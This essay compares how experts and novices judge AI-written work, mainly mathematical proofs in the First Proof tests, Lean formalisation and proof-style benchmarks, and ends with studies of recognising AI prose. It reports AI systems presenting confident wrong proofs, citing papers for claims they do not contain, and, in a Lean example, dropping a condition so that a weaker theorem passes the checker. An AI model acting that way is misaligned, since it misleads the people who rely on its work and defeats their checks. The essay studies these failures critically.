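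Mathematicians do not seem to know exactly how they check proofs. In earlier interviews, some said that they skim a proof for its overall structure before going through the details. The mathematicians in this experiment used half their reading time, on average, before they first looked at the last line. One said afterwards that she usually scans a proof first, but her recorded eye movements did not match that description. These arguments were very short and may not have needed skimming. However, *Watching mathematicians read mathematics*, a later study of experts reading whole research papers, found no evidence of skimming either.

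A classroom exercise by Zerr and Zerr (2011), which *Mathematical Proofs 101* summarises, also suggests that students often miss errors. Students used a worksheet to review each other's homework and judged 38 percent of 52 incorrect proofs to be correct.

### A mistake in polished prose

AI has made the quality of the writing an unreliable guide to whether a proof is correct. In Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, says AI "has broken that signal". He explains that terrible mathematicians used to be terrible mathematical writers too and would emphasise the wrong things, so a reader could often tell from the writing that something was wrong.

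The following false proof is an invented, more polished version of the third clear mistake in the table. It concerns primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, such as 5, 13 and 17.

> Claim: infinitely many primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. Suppose there are only finitely many, p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, and let a = p₁p₂⋯pₙ + 4. Each prime on the list leaves remainder 1, so their product does too, and adding 4 does not change the remainder, so a also leaves remainder 1. By unique factorisation, a has a prime factor q that also leaves remainder 1. But q cannot be on the list, because every prime on the list divides the product and none of them divides 4. The list was therefore incomplete, which is a contradiction.

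A novice can confirm the arithmetic with a few examples and would probably also accept the sentence about unique factorisation, because the theorem is real and the sentence sounds plausible. An expert would ask why a prime factor of a should leave the same remainder as a. Unique factorisation only guarantees that a is a product of primes in exactly one way. Two primes that each leave remainder 3 can multiply to a number that leaves remainder 1, as in 3 × 3 = 9. The proof fails if the list contains only the prime 5, because a is then 5 + 4 = 9, which has no prime factor of the required kind.

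The mistake is hard to notice partly because the claim is true, so testing it reveals nothing wrong. A very similar argument does work for primes that leave remainder 3. A number that leaves remainder 3 must have at least one prime factor that does too, because its factors are all odd, and if they all left remainder 1, so would their product. A student who has seen that proof may accept this one because it looks familiar.

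In the experiment, 8 of the 18 undergraduates accepted the original version, which states the false step openly without mentioning any theorem. More of them might have accepted the polished version, but Inglis and Alcock did not test the effect of style.

### Specialists checking research proofs

First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, tests AI on problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. In February 2026, the organisers posted a first batch of ten problems and gave the public about a week to work on them, with no formal grading. The organisers found that AI models produced confident proofs of all ten problems, but only two were correct (Howlett, 2026, *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*).

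OpenAI also tried the problems with an internal model and some human supervision. Six days after publishing its proofs, it wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it had first thought its proof of the second problem was probably correct. It now believed the proof was wrong, after reading the organisers' commentary and analysis by other mathematicians. Several of its other proofs were still under review. Moskowitz writes in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* that the organisers found some of the solutions they received "nearly impossible to vet".

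The second batch, in June 2026, was much more formal. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four AI systems on ten new problems, each with a human proof of at most eight pages. One system was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three were harnesses, programs that call one or more models many times to draft and check a proof. One harness produced nothing for one problem because of a technical fault, which left 39 solutions.

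The people who wrote the problems suggested referees from their own fields. Thirty agreed to take part, three for each problem, and met at Harvard for two days. Each solution had a random animal name, such as Ocelot or Badger, so the referees did not know which system had written it. At least two referees reported on each solution, and the organisers combined their reports into a single grade.

| Grade | Meaning | Solutions |
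|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Only disagreements about style | 5 |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct, or poor writing or citations | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw that needs significant work | 3 |
| Reject | No clear way to save the approach | 19 |

The top two grades counted as a pass, and 17 of the 39 solutions passed, covering seven of the ten problems. To separate minor from major errors, the organisers asked referees whether they would trust a mathematician who knew the field to fix the error without anyone checking the correction. This rule is sensible but depends on the referee's confidence, and some solutions were borderline. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* therefore gives the best system's score as "six or seven" out of ten.

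The referees repeatedly noticed that the AI solutions explained routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones. Some solutions called a key claim standard without justifying it, or cited papers that did not contain it. This complicates Tao's point about writing, because although the AI systems emphasised the wrong things, as bad mathematicians do, a reader can notice this only if they know which steps are hard. Other readers may mistake pages of careful routine work for rigour.

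Fluency was also a poor guide to correctness, so a lay judge who preferred the clearer text would have chosen the wrong proof. The referees found ChatGPT's solution to a problem about matroids (structures that generalise the idea of independence) generally lucid and readable, but it lacked the most important step. They found two correct solutions to a problem about lattices unmotivated or badly written.

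Abouzaid and colleagues write that a non-expert would find one of ChatGPT's errors hard to isolate. The problem was whether a certain random process has at most one steady state. ChatGPT presented a complete proof that relied on a published theorem. The theorem guarantees a property for almost every starting point, but ChatGPT cited it as if it covered all of them. The exceptions matter because a second steady state could exist entirely among them.

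A careful non-expert might have caught other mistakes. For a problem in geometry, ChatGPT quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to Proposition 9.1 of a real paper by the problem's author, which contains no such statement. Anyone who looked up the proposition could have seen that it did not match, although a novice might have assumed that experts would find the match obvious. In a probability problem, ChatGPT cited papers for an inequality that they did not contain. Anyone who looked up the citations could have seen that the inequality was missing, but only someone who knew the field, as the referees did, would have realised that it could hardly be a standard result, because even a slightly weaker version would prove a form of an open conjecture.

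Even the specialists found some solutions difficult. One proof used a supposedly known fact that is not in the literature. The referees thought the fact was probably true and spent a long time trying to prove it, then debated whether the solution deserved major revisions or rejection. Moskowitz reports that some correct solutions were so strange or clumsy that a mathematician needed hours to decipher them. In their reports, the referees also compared the AI solutions with the human proofs, which is not possible for an AI proof of an open problem because no human proof exists.

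A third batch followed in October 2026, with five systems and human proofs of up to 12 pages. Thirty reviewers again graded anonymised solutions, but now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Wrong proofs could receive negative marks for correctness, while a blank answer or an admitted partial result received zero. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that this scoring takes into account the work of reading a wrong proof.

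First Proof (2026) reports that the best system, a harness called ProofCouncil, solved nine of the ten problems, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven. Every problem was solved by at least one system. Exposition was still weak, and about a third of ProofCouncil's solutions had a negative average score for it. Only one of its ten answers failed on correctness, so at least two of its correct proofs must have been badly written.

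*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Anthropic's entry, Siege, submitted solutions to five problems and nothing for five others. Submitting nothing for those five spared referees from reading up to five wrong proofs. But Siege solved only three of the problems it submitted solutions to, and the other two solutions fell short, so a reader could not trust a solution just because Siege had submitted it.

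The two batches used different problems and scoring rules, so their scores give only a rough measure of progress. The better results also do not make checking much easier. When nine proofs in ten are right, a reader still has to find the wrong one, and may read less carefully after seeing so many correct proofs.

### Competition problems and how often judges agree

*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov and colleagues, 2025), an early test of whether AI could write proofs, found serious flaws in language models' proofs for the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. The paper is now mainly of historical interest. In July 2025, an OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. In October 2026, OpenAI released AI-written papers on 372 open problems across most areas of mathematics. According to *On mass-produced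 math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the papers fully solve 63 percent of these problems and settle special cases of another 27 percent.

Competition proofs remain useful for studying how reliable human judges are, because they are short and have known solutions. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges graded 5,062 proofs that six AI models had written for 1,010 mostly high-school-level problems. The judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stage of their country's selection for it. They were therefore chosen for how well they had solved similar problems, whereas First Proof chose referees who do research on the subject of the proofs.

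The judges marked each proof correct or incorrect and explained why. They could see an official solution when available, and could skip a proof that was too convoluted or outside their knowledge. Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4 percent of them. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, so clearer instructions could not have prevented them.

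The judges marked 43 percent of all the proofs as correct. If that share also held for the proofs with two grades, two judges who guessed in those proportions would agree 0.43² + 0.57² = 0.51 of the time, and kappa would be:

(0.904 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = 0.80

That is about twice the kappa of 0.41 that literary experts reached when comparing human passages with those of prompted models. Judges have less room to disagree about a proof than about fiction, because a proof usually either has an error or doesn't.

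Dekoninck and colleagues also estimate how often a single judge is wrong. If each judge errs with probability p, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904, which gives p ≈ 0.05

The true error rate could be higher, because the judges' mistakes are probably not independent. A step that looks right to one former competitor may well look right to another, and when both miss the same error, the calculation treats them as two correct judges who agree. Later in the project, the judges saw a list of possible problems from an AI model, which could have led them to notice and miss the same things. Dekoninck and colleagues found no significant change in how often the judges agreed with the model's own verdicts when they had these lists.

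A non-expert with an answer key can check a final answer, but this is a poor substitute for checking the proof. On problems with a numerical answer, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro found about the same number of correct answers, but requiring a valid proof as well reduced o3's score by almost 30 percent and Gemini's by only 8 percent. The models' own confidence was also not much help in identifying wrong solutions. Of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, only 114 included a statement that the model could not solve the problem, and o3 wrote 109 of those.

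The evidence that experts judge AI proofs better than novices do comes from separate studies. Inglis and Alcock compared the two groups, but on short arguments from before AI could write proofs. First Proof and the Open Proof Corpus used AI proofs, but only experts judged them. It seems safe to infer that undergraduates would judge the First Proof solutions badly, since many could not follow the problems. It is less clear how much worse than specialists they would be at judging AI proofs at their own level, or how well a mathematician from another field would judge solutions to the research problems. The First Proof solutions and referee reports are public, so researchers could give the same solutions to specialists, other mathematicians and advanced students and compare their verdicts.

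### What a formal proof leaves to check

Experts also sometimes accept wrong proofs written by people. When Andrew Wiles presented his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, his audience applauded and newspapers around the world reported the result. A reviewer then found a significant flaw, which took Wiles another year to fix. Formal proof is meant to prevent such errors. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic.

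Lean can check whether a proof is correct regardless of the reader's expertise or how polished the writing is. It would reject the false proof about primes because nobody can derive the step about the prime factor q. It would also have rejected the step with the "almost every" mistake, because a theorem about almost every starting point cannot justify a step that needs every point. An author can still tell Lean to assume an unproved statement, such as the invented Proposition 9.1, but Lean can list every assumption a proof depends on. In Live Science, Tao says that making AI write formal proofs would, in principle, solve most of the problem of convincing but wrong arguments.

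The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. The claim that infinitely many primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4 could look like this in Lean:

```lean
theorem many_primes :
  ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > n ∧ p.Prime ∧ p % 4 = 1
```

In words, for every number n there is a larger prime p that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. If such a prime exists beyond every n, there must be infinitely many. Now suppose an AI system leaves out one condition:

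```lean
theorem many_primes :
  ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ p % 4 = 1
```

This version still has the right name and looks much like the first, but p no longer has to be larger than n. The prime 5 works for every n, so the theorem only establishes that at least one such prime exists. A one-line proof of it would be correct, and Lean would accept it.

A student who can read Lean might find this mistake. Research statements are harder to check because they often depend on long chains of definitions. In the second batch of First Proof, one system invented a wrong definition of "proper proximality", a technical property of certain algebras, and based its whole argument on it. If the system had written that definition in Lean, the kernel could not have detected that it was wrong. To notice the mistake, a reader would have to know the concept and enough Lean to read the definition. Checking a formal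 proof therefore still requires expertise, but the computer checks the proof itself, so the expert only has to read the statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter.

A mathematician also has to judge whether a result matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) notes about an earlier set of ten OpenAI results with Lean proofs.

People can still have a lot to check after an AI produces a proof, as OpenAI's October release shows. Leech and colleagues report that 42 percent of the 372 results came with a complete Lean proof. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, though Leech and colleagues note that repairs are normal in research mathematics.

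People have to read the proofs of the remaining 216 or so results. In the second batch of First Proof, 30 specialists spent two days checking 39 solutions, or about a day and a half of one person's time for each. At that rate, checking the 216 would take more than 300 working days of specialists' time, and specialists would have to be available in almost every area of mathematics.

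## What do mathematicians still judge once a proof is known to be correct?

Once a proof is known to be correct, mathematicians still care whether it shows why the theorem is true, whether its ideas will work elsewhere, whether it contains unnecessary steps, and how it connects with results they already know. Two correct proofs of the same theorem can differ greatly in all of these.

### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines and in 76,000

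Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and looked forward to work that would "help explain the new ideas in this proof". Readers needed that help because only one of more than 175,000 files contained comments, according to Jay's *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (2026), and Alpöge had written a four-page announcement but no paper setting out the argument.

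Volunteers first tried to shorten the proof by deleting code that the final theorem did not use. They could remove only about 8 percent, and what remained would not compile. The theorem depended on almost every line, though the reasoning was often needlessly long. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines, again using Claude. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful cloud server, while the new one takes an hour or two on an ordinary computer.

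Both proofs are correct, but the shorter one shows that the theorem does not depend on the steps it omits, so a mathematician looking for the main ideas has far less to search through. Line count is still a poor guide to a proof's readability. Sernau's team also published an edition meant for reading, with documentation and a guide to the files, and its code is about four times as long as the compact version's.

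Experts still want an account of the proof in ordinary mathematical language. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) calls the original "basically incomprehensible", but readers soon extracted an outline. The hypothesis is that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on one line. According to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, an online guide, the proof first establishes an upper bound on certain sums over prime numbers. A zero to the right of the line would contradict that bound, and a symmetry of the function then rules out zeros to the left. The last two steps use well-understood methods, and the difficult step is establishing the bound.

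Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has started to fill in the rest in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, a 265-page draft guide he wrote with help from three AI systems. The guide reduces the bound to thirteen statements in classical terms but does not yet prove any of them outright. Lean has checked the whole argument, so the gaps are only in the explanation.

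### Two correct proofs of a small theorem

A much smaller theorem shows what mathematicians are looking for. For every positive whole number n, n³ − n is divisible by 6. One way to prove this is to divide n by 6 and call the remainder r. Then n³ − n leaves the same remainder as r³ − r, and there are only six cases to check:

| r | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r³ − r | 0 | 0 | 6 | 24 | 60 | 120 |

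Every number in the second row is divisible by 6, so the theorem is true. Another proof starts by factorising:

n³ − n = (n − 1) × n × (n + 1)

These are three consecutive numbers. At least one of them is even and exactly one is a multiple of 3, so their product is a multiple of 6.

Lean would accept either proof, but the factorisation gives more insight. Someone who reads only the table might think the 6 was a coincidence, while the factorisation shows where it comes from. Its idea can also be reused to show that n⁵ − 5n³ + 4n, which is the product of five consecutive numbers, is always divisible by 120. The table method would work there too, but it would need 120 columns, so the factorisation is also more economical.

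A third proof shows fit with the literature most clearly. A mathematician may recognise (n + 1) × n × (n − 1) / 6 as the number of ways to choose three people from a group of n + 1, which must be a whole number. This proof takes one line and connects the theorem to a different part of mathematics. But a school student who has never met the formula would probably get the least from this proof, and might prefer the table, which requires no clever idea and is easy to check.

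### Scoring the style of correct proofs

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues tried to measure some of these qualities in *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026). Their benchmark, ProofRank, compares AI solutions for 382 high-school-level competition problems on five metrics. Other language models do most of the judging.

| Metric | How ProofRank measures it | Highest-rated model |
|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | How much a model can shorten the proof without changing its logic | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
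| Computational ease | An LLM judge picks the proof with less laborious calculation | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
| Cognitive simplicity | An LLM judge picks the proof that is easier to follow | GPT-5.4 |
| Diversity | How many different methods a model uses in four attempts, and how evenly | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| Adaptivity | Whether a model can solve the problem by a method it has been told to use | GPT-5.6 Sol |

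The researchers measure conciseness by dividing the number of words in a proof by the number in its shortened version. Proofs by Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 3.5, so more than two-thirds of their words were unnecessary. Except for adaptivity, a high rating is not always better, because a novice may need the steps that an expert would cut.

ProofRank compares two solutions only when both are correct, because wrong solutions often look attractively simple. When the researchers dropped this condition, the ratings of the five most accurate models fell in 18 of 20 cases.

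A model's accuracy was a weak guide to its style, with a correlation between 0.2 and 0.4 for each of the first four metrics. The correlation with adaptivity was 0.89, but adaptivity requires a correct solution. Models could change their style when asked, but a strong instruction to be brief reduced accuracy by a median of 10.9 percentage points, mainly because models skipped important steps or asserted them without proof.

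These metrics measure economy and readability better than insight. Petrov and colleagues asked people to judge insight and elegance but left both out of the ratings. Competition problems are also a poor test of how well a proof fits the literature, because contestants don't have to relate their solutions to anyone else's research.

### How AI proves Euclid

In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) come closer to studying how a proof fits with earlier results. They had AI models prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, the Greek textbook of geometry and number theory. For each proposition, the model received the statement and a list of the definitions, axioms and earlier propositions it could cite, but not Euclid's proof. Claude Opus 4.6 worked through the book three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each.

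An AI judge then compared each proof with Euclid's, in a standard English translation. If both cited exactly the same earlier results, they counted as a perfect match. Otherwise the judge looked for errors, such as a missing case or a step that did not follow. If it found none, it compared the main intermediate conclusions. It classed proofs that shared these as taking the same path, even if one gave more detail, and the rest as taking different paths. Two of the researchers reviewed the 29 suspected errors, all in proofs by Opus, and confirmed 26. They also agreed with the judge on a sample of 18 different-path proofs, though they found four of them borderline.

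| Model | Same citations | Same path, different detail | Different path | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (three runs) | 4.6% | 67.0% | 26.6% | 1.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6.0% | 86.7% | 7.3% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.9% | 63.4% | 34.6% | 0% |

The models differ a lot in how often they depart from Euclid's approach, so the table alone is weak support for a single AI style. The proofs' citations are better evidence. About 40 percent of Opus's citations were to definitions and axioms, compared with 13 percent of Euclid's, and the other two models relied on them at least as heavily. Li and colleagues call this "building from the ground up". For example, Proposition 5.18 says that if a is to b as c is to d, then a + b is to b as c + d is to d. Euclid derives it from three earlier theorems, while the AI proof uses the definition of proportion directly.

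Part of this difference probably arises because the models were told to list everything they used, whereas Euclid often leaves definitions and axioms unstated. That can't be the whole explanation, because the models still cited earlier theorems than Euclid did when the researchers counted only theorems. Telling GPT-6 Astra to prefer established results made almost no difference. But Euclid is the only human in the comparison, and another geometer might differ from him as much as the models do. Li and colleagues did not test whether readers found the AI proofs harder to understand.

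In the first proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the final argument needed only 6.6 percent of the code, and the rest built tools for it. Jay reports that many of those tools were established theories missing from Lean's library. A human author could have cited them in a sentence, but anyone proving the theorem in Lean by this route would have had to build them, so the amount of code spent on tools isn't clear evidence of the same habit.

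### What mathematicians want from a solved problem

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to AI companies using famous problems as benchmarks. Tao (2026), a signatory, published their statement in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medallists argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new insights. Other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify the solution until, ideally, a student could learn it from a textbook.

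The Riemann hypothesis proof came two months later and fits much of this complaint, since the search for its ideas began only after the theorem was proved. But AI also helped to shorten the proof and write Rubinstein's guide, and both tasks are part of the work the medallists want done. They accept in their statement that AI could improve and speed up mathematical understanding. They object to rushed announcements that leave no time to isolate the new ideas, write them up properly and credit earlier work.

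Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, takes a similar view, drawing on the late Fields medallist William Thurston, who thought the important question was how mathematicians advance human understanding, not how they prove theorems. Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, agrees with much of the letter he discusses in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026). He describes a spectrum from mathematicians who value understanding because it helps them solve problems to those who value problems because they lead to understanding. He thinks the letter might seem to imply that temperaments like his are wrong. Two experts could therefore agree that a proof offers little insight and still disagree about how much that matters.

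Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, expects the medallists' objections to seem less convincing over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he argues that ideas of what counts as understanding have changed before. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. He thinks groups of mathematicians can interpret AI proofs in the same way. Nguyen works for a company that builds such AI systems, but the classification is a real precedent, and people have begun to interpret the Riemann proof this way in the early guides to it.

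A harder case would be a theorem with no short proof. Before Alpöge's announcement, Bachman imagined in *The Leiden Declaration* that the shortest proof of the Riemann hypothesis had 10 billion lines. The 76,000-line version shows that this theorem has a shorter proof than that, but other theorems may not.

Mathematicians can also dislike a correct proof even when it is short enough to read. In *Beauty Is a Trap?*, Orzel reports on a talk by Nikhil Srivastava, one of the organisers of First Proof, about an AI solution to a problem he had contributed. Srivastava accepted that the solution was correct but said he was "repulsed". Each step was valid, but he could not see why anyone would take it. The proof he had found with his students made one large jump to a different kind of mathematical object, after which the rest seemed inevitable.

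Srivastava was comparing the AI's work with his own and knew which was which, so his comparison was not neutral. But he was not simply hostile to AI, since he found another AI proof, of a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, much more pleasing. There were two obvious ways to begin that proof. Mathematicians had been drawn to the one with clever tricks, but the AI took the plainer one, and it worked. Orzel wonders whether a taste for elegance makes people miss proofs. This case suggests that it can, at least when they are choosing where to start. Their taste may still be a good guide to which finished proofs are worth studying.

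### Agreement about good proofs

Petrov and colleagues ran a small test of whether people agree about these qualities. Three of the researchers and one outsider with International Mathematical Olympiad-level experience compared pairs of AI solutions. Two of them judged each of about 60 pairs. Agreement counted as 100 percent if both gave the same answer, 50 percent if only one had a preference, and 0 if they preferred different solutions.

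| Quality | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Insight | 85% |
| Computational ease | 85% |
| Elegance | 83% |
| Cognitive simplicity | 81% |
| Conciseness | 58% |

Without ties, chance agreement would be about 50 percent, and kappa would be 0.70 for insight but only 0.16 for conciseness. If ties were common, chance agreement would be higher and both kappas would be lower.

The judges had trained for competitions and mostly knew each other. The researchers agreed with each other about elegance 89 percent of the time, but with the outsider only 73 percent of the time. The second figure comes from just 22 pairs, so the difference could be due to chance, or the colleagues may have come to share a taste.

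Inglis and Aberdein found much less agreement among mathematicians than ProofRank did. In *Beauty Is Not Simplicity* (2015), they found that mathematicians' descriptions of proofs varied along four dimensions, namely aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision, and that beauty was almost unrelated to simplicity. In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal* (2016), they asked mathematicians to rate a single proof and found widespread disagreement on all four dimensions. The different tasks may explain some of the contrast with ProofRank, since two people can agree on which of two proofs is more elegant without agreeing on how elegant either is.

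The ProofRank judges agreed least about conciseness, even though it seems the easiest of the five qualities to define. They said afterwards that they had often tried to estimate how much text could be removed, but different proofs were wordy in different places and the judges noticed different parts. They mostly agreed about insight, which had a much vaguer definition: whether a solution introduces ideas or techniques that transfer to other problems. Being able to state a rule for a quality is apparently different from being able to recognise it, which fits Polanyi's account of tacit knowledge.

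If so, students probably learn this judgement mostly by working on problems. Gowers recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He listed the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those, and noticed a simple pattern. When a teacher later covered such sequences, he understood them much better than he would have otherwise. This is one person's memory from half a century ago, and neither ProofRank nor the Euclid study tested whether training changes how people judge proofs.

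## Is the gap due to knowing the subject, or to knowing AI?

Knowing a subject can change how people judge work in it, even when no AI is involved. Poets and students disagreed about haiku in 2008, and mathematicians caught mistakes in short arguments that undergraduates accepted. But experts may mark down AI work because they recognise it as AI and dislike it for that reason, rather than because the work is worse.

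To answer this question, researchers need to separate the effects of skill in the field, familiarity with AI output, and being told who made the work. This is difficult because many people have both literary skill and familiarity with AI. The literary experts who judged imitations of famous authors had all taught undergraduate writing, so they had probably read many student essays written with ChatGPT. Researchers can hide the author's name, but judges can still guess who wrote the text.

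### Who recognises AI writing

People who often write with AI are very good at recognising AI prose. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired people to read 300 non-fiction articles and decide whether a person or an AI had written each one. The AI articles came from GPT-4o, Claude and o1. A majority vote among five frequent users was wrong about only one article, although none of the five had received training or feedback. People who rarely used such models did little better than chance. The paper calls the frequent users "experts", but their expertise was in AI prose rather than the subjects of the articles.

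The majority vote makes each person look more accurate than they were. If each of the five is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

This comes to about 1 in 300 when p is 0.07. A single frequent user could therefore have been wrong about 7 percent of the time, or somewhat less if the five tended to make the same mistakes. Even a 7 percent error rate is far better than most people's. In Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), *Can Humans Tell?*, 1,054 people could not reliably tell news articles by six language models from human ones. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), people trying to tell AI from human justifications for moral and other choices did better than chance, but were right less than 75 percent of the time.

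The frequent users relied heavily on words that AI models overuse, but they also mentioned formality, originality and clarity. People also judge quality by originality and clarity, so a reader who finds an article unoriginal may treat that as a sign of AI, a fault, or both.

Knowing an author's work well helps less than one might expect in telling it from an AI imitation. Before ChatGPT came out, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser fine-tuned GPT-3 on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett for *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023). They asked Dennett and the model the same ten questions and kept the model's first four usable answers to each. Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work tried to pick his answer from the five. They were right 51 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing, but the researchers had expected them to do much better. Readers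 of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, while ordinary participants were near chance.

The two tests were too different to show whether familiarity with AI matters more than knowledge of the subject. The Dennett experts had to choose among five short answers, four of them written by a model trained to sound like him. The frequent users judged whole articles by models without such training. Also, hardly anyone in 2022 had read enough AI prose to learn its patterns.

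In two of the experiments in *Bot or not*, Sears and Weisberg had 905 adults read a human story and a ChatGPT story and guess which was which. People who said they knew a lot about AI did better, but people who said they knew a lot about fiction did not. Both kinds of knowledge were self-reported, and someone who reads many novels may have no literary training. Keen readers also did poorly in a blind test by the fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence, who asked visitors to his blog to rate eight stories of about 350 words. Four authors, including Robin Hobb, wrote the human stories. Together they have sold around 15 million books, according to Lawrence (2025). PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that the voters could not reliably identify the AI stories and preferred them.

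### Recognising AI and disliking it

In one of Sears and Weisberg's guessing experiments, about 40 percent of the answers were correct, and in the other, 52 percent were, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*. People who notice no difference between two stories should be right about half the time. The 40 percent result suggests that many readers noticed a difference but drew the wrong conclusion, perhaps because they assumed that a person had written the story they liked better.

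One reader in Porter and Machery's study of AI poetry found a T. S. Eliot poem confusing and seems to have taken that as evidence that a machine wrote it. Smithsonian Magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare?* quotes the reader's complaint that the lines did not "COME FROM SOMEONE THAT HAS FEELINGS".

This makes it hard to test the rival explanation by asking judges to guess the author. If experts give low ratings to the passages they think are by AI, they may have recognised the AI and lowered their ratings, or disliked the passages and then concluded that AI wrote them. The order of the questions helps a little, because a judge who guesses the author first will probably have AI in mind when rating the text.

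Recognising AI does not always lead to a lower rating. The non-experts in Ismayilzada and colleagues' study usually recognised the AI stories and still preferred them. If recognition explains the experts' low ratings, experts must mind AI authorship more than other people do, or associate it with particular faults.

### What the AI detector adds

Chakrabarty and colleagues ran their excerpts through Pangram, a program that scores how likely a text is to be AI-written, instead of asking readers to guess. Pangram flagged 97 percent of the excerpts by prompted models and none of the human ones. It flagged only 3 percent of the excerpts by fine-tuned models.

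The researchers then tested whether the score predicted readers' choices. Among experts judging prompted AI, moving from the lowest score to the highest divided the odds of choosing an excerpt by about 6.3 for stylistic fidelity and 7.5 for quality. General readers did not penalise detectable text. This looks like evidence that experts dislike what they can recognise, but the numbers are almost identical to the experiment's main results:

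| Readers | Question | Odds ratio, AI against human | Odds ratio, highest against lowest detector score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Quality | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Experts | Fidelity | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| General readers | Quality | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| General readers | Fidelity | 1.06 | 1.03 |

The last column comes from the published coefficients, which are logarithms of odds ratios. For general readers judging quality, the coefficient is −2.01 + 2.61 = 0.60, so the odds ratio is e^0.60 = 1.82.

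The columns match because Pangram gave nearly every AI excerpt a high score and every human excerpt a low one. "More detectable" therefore meant little more than "written by AI", so the analysis mostly repeats the finding that experts preferred the human excerpts and adds very little about why.

A better test is to compare AI excerpts that were about equally detectable. Pangram missed only four or five of the 150 prompted excerpts, so even if all of those were by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it flagged about nine in ten of Claude's. Yet experts chose Claude's excerpts for quality more than twice as often as GPT-4o's, so being detectable by software was not enough to make experts reject a passage. The rival explanation could still be partly right, because writing teachers probably knew ChatGPT's style best and may not have recognised Claude's.

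The fine-tuning results have a similar weakness. The penalty for a high score largely disappeared among experts, but only one of the 30 fine-tuned excerpts (3 percent) scored high enough to be flagged. The other scores could still vary below that cut-off, but experts had almost no clearly detectable text to penalise. We therefore can't tell whether they had stopped minding the signs of AI or just no longer saw any.

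### Clichés as faults and as signs

Chakrabarty and colleagues also looked for features of the text that might link the detector's score to the experts' choices. They used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the relationship between two things passes through a third. For example, high-scoring text might contain more clichés, which might lead experts to reject it. Measurable style features, particularly the density of clichés, accounted for 16.4 percent of the relationship among experts. After fine-tuning, they accounted for 1.3 percent, which was not statistically different from zero.

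An effect of 16.4 percent is small. If it applies to the verdicts on quality, removing it would shrink the coefficient from −2.01 to −1.68. The share of judgements in which experts chose prompted AI would then rise from 27 percent to about 30 percent, still well short of half. According to the paper's summary, fine-tuning reversed the experts' preference because it removed quirks such as clichés. That may be true, but most of the effect must come from something these features did not capture, such as voice, or the over-explaining that experts criticised in one imitation of Annie Ernaux.

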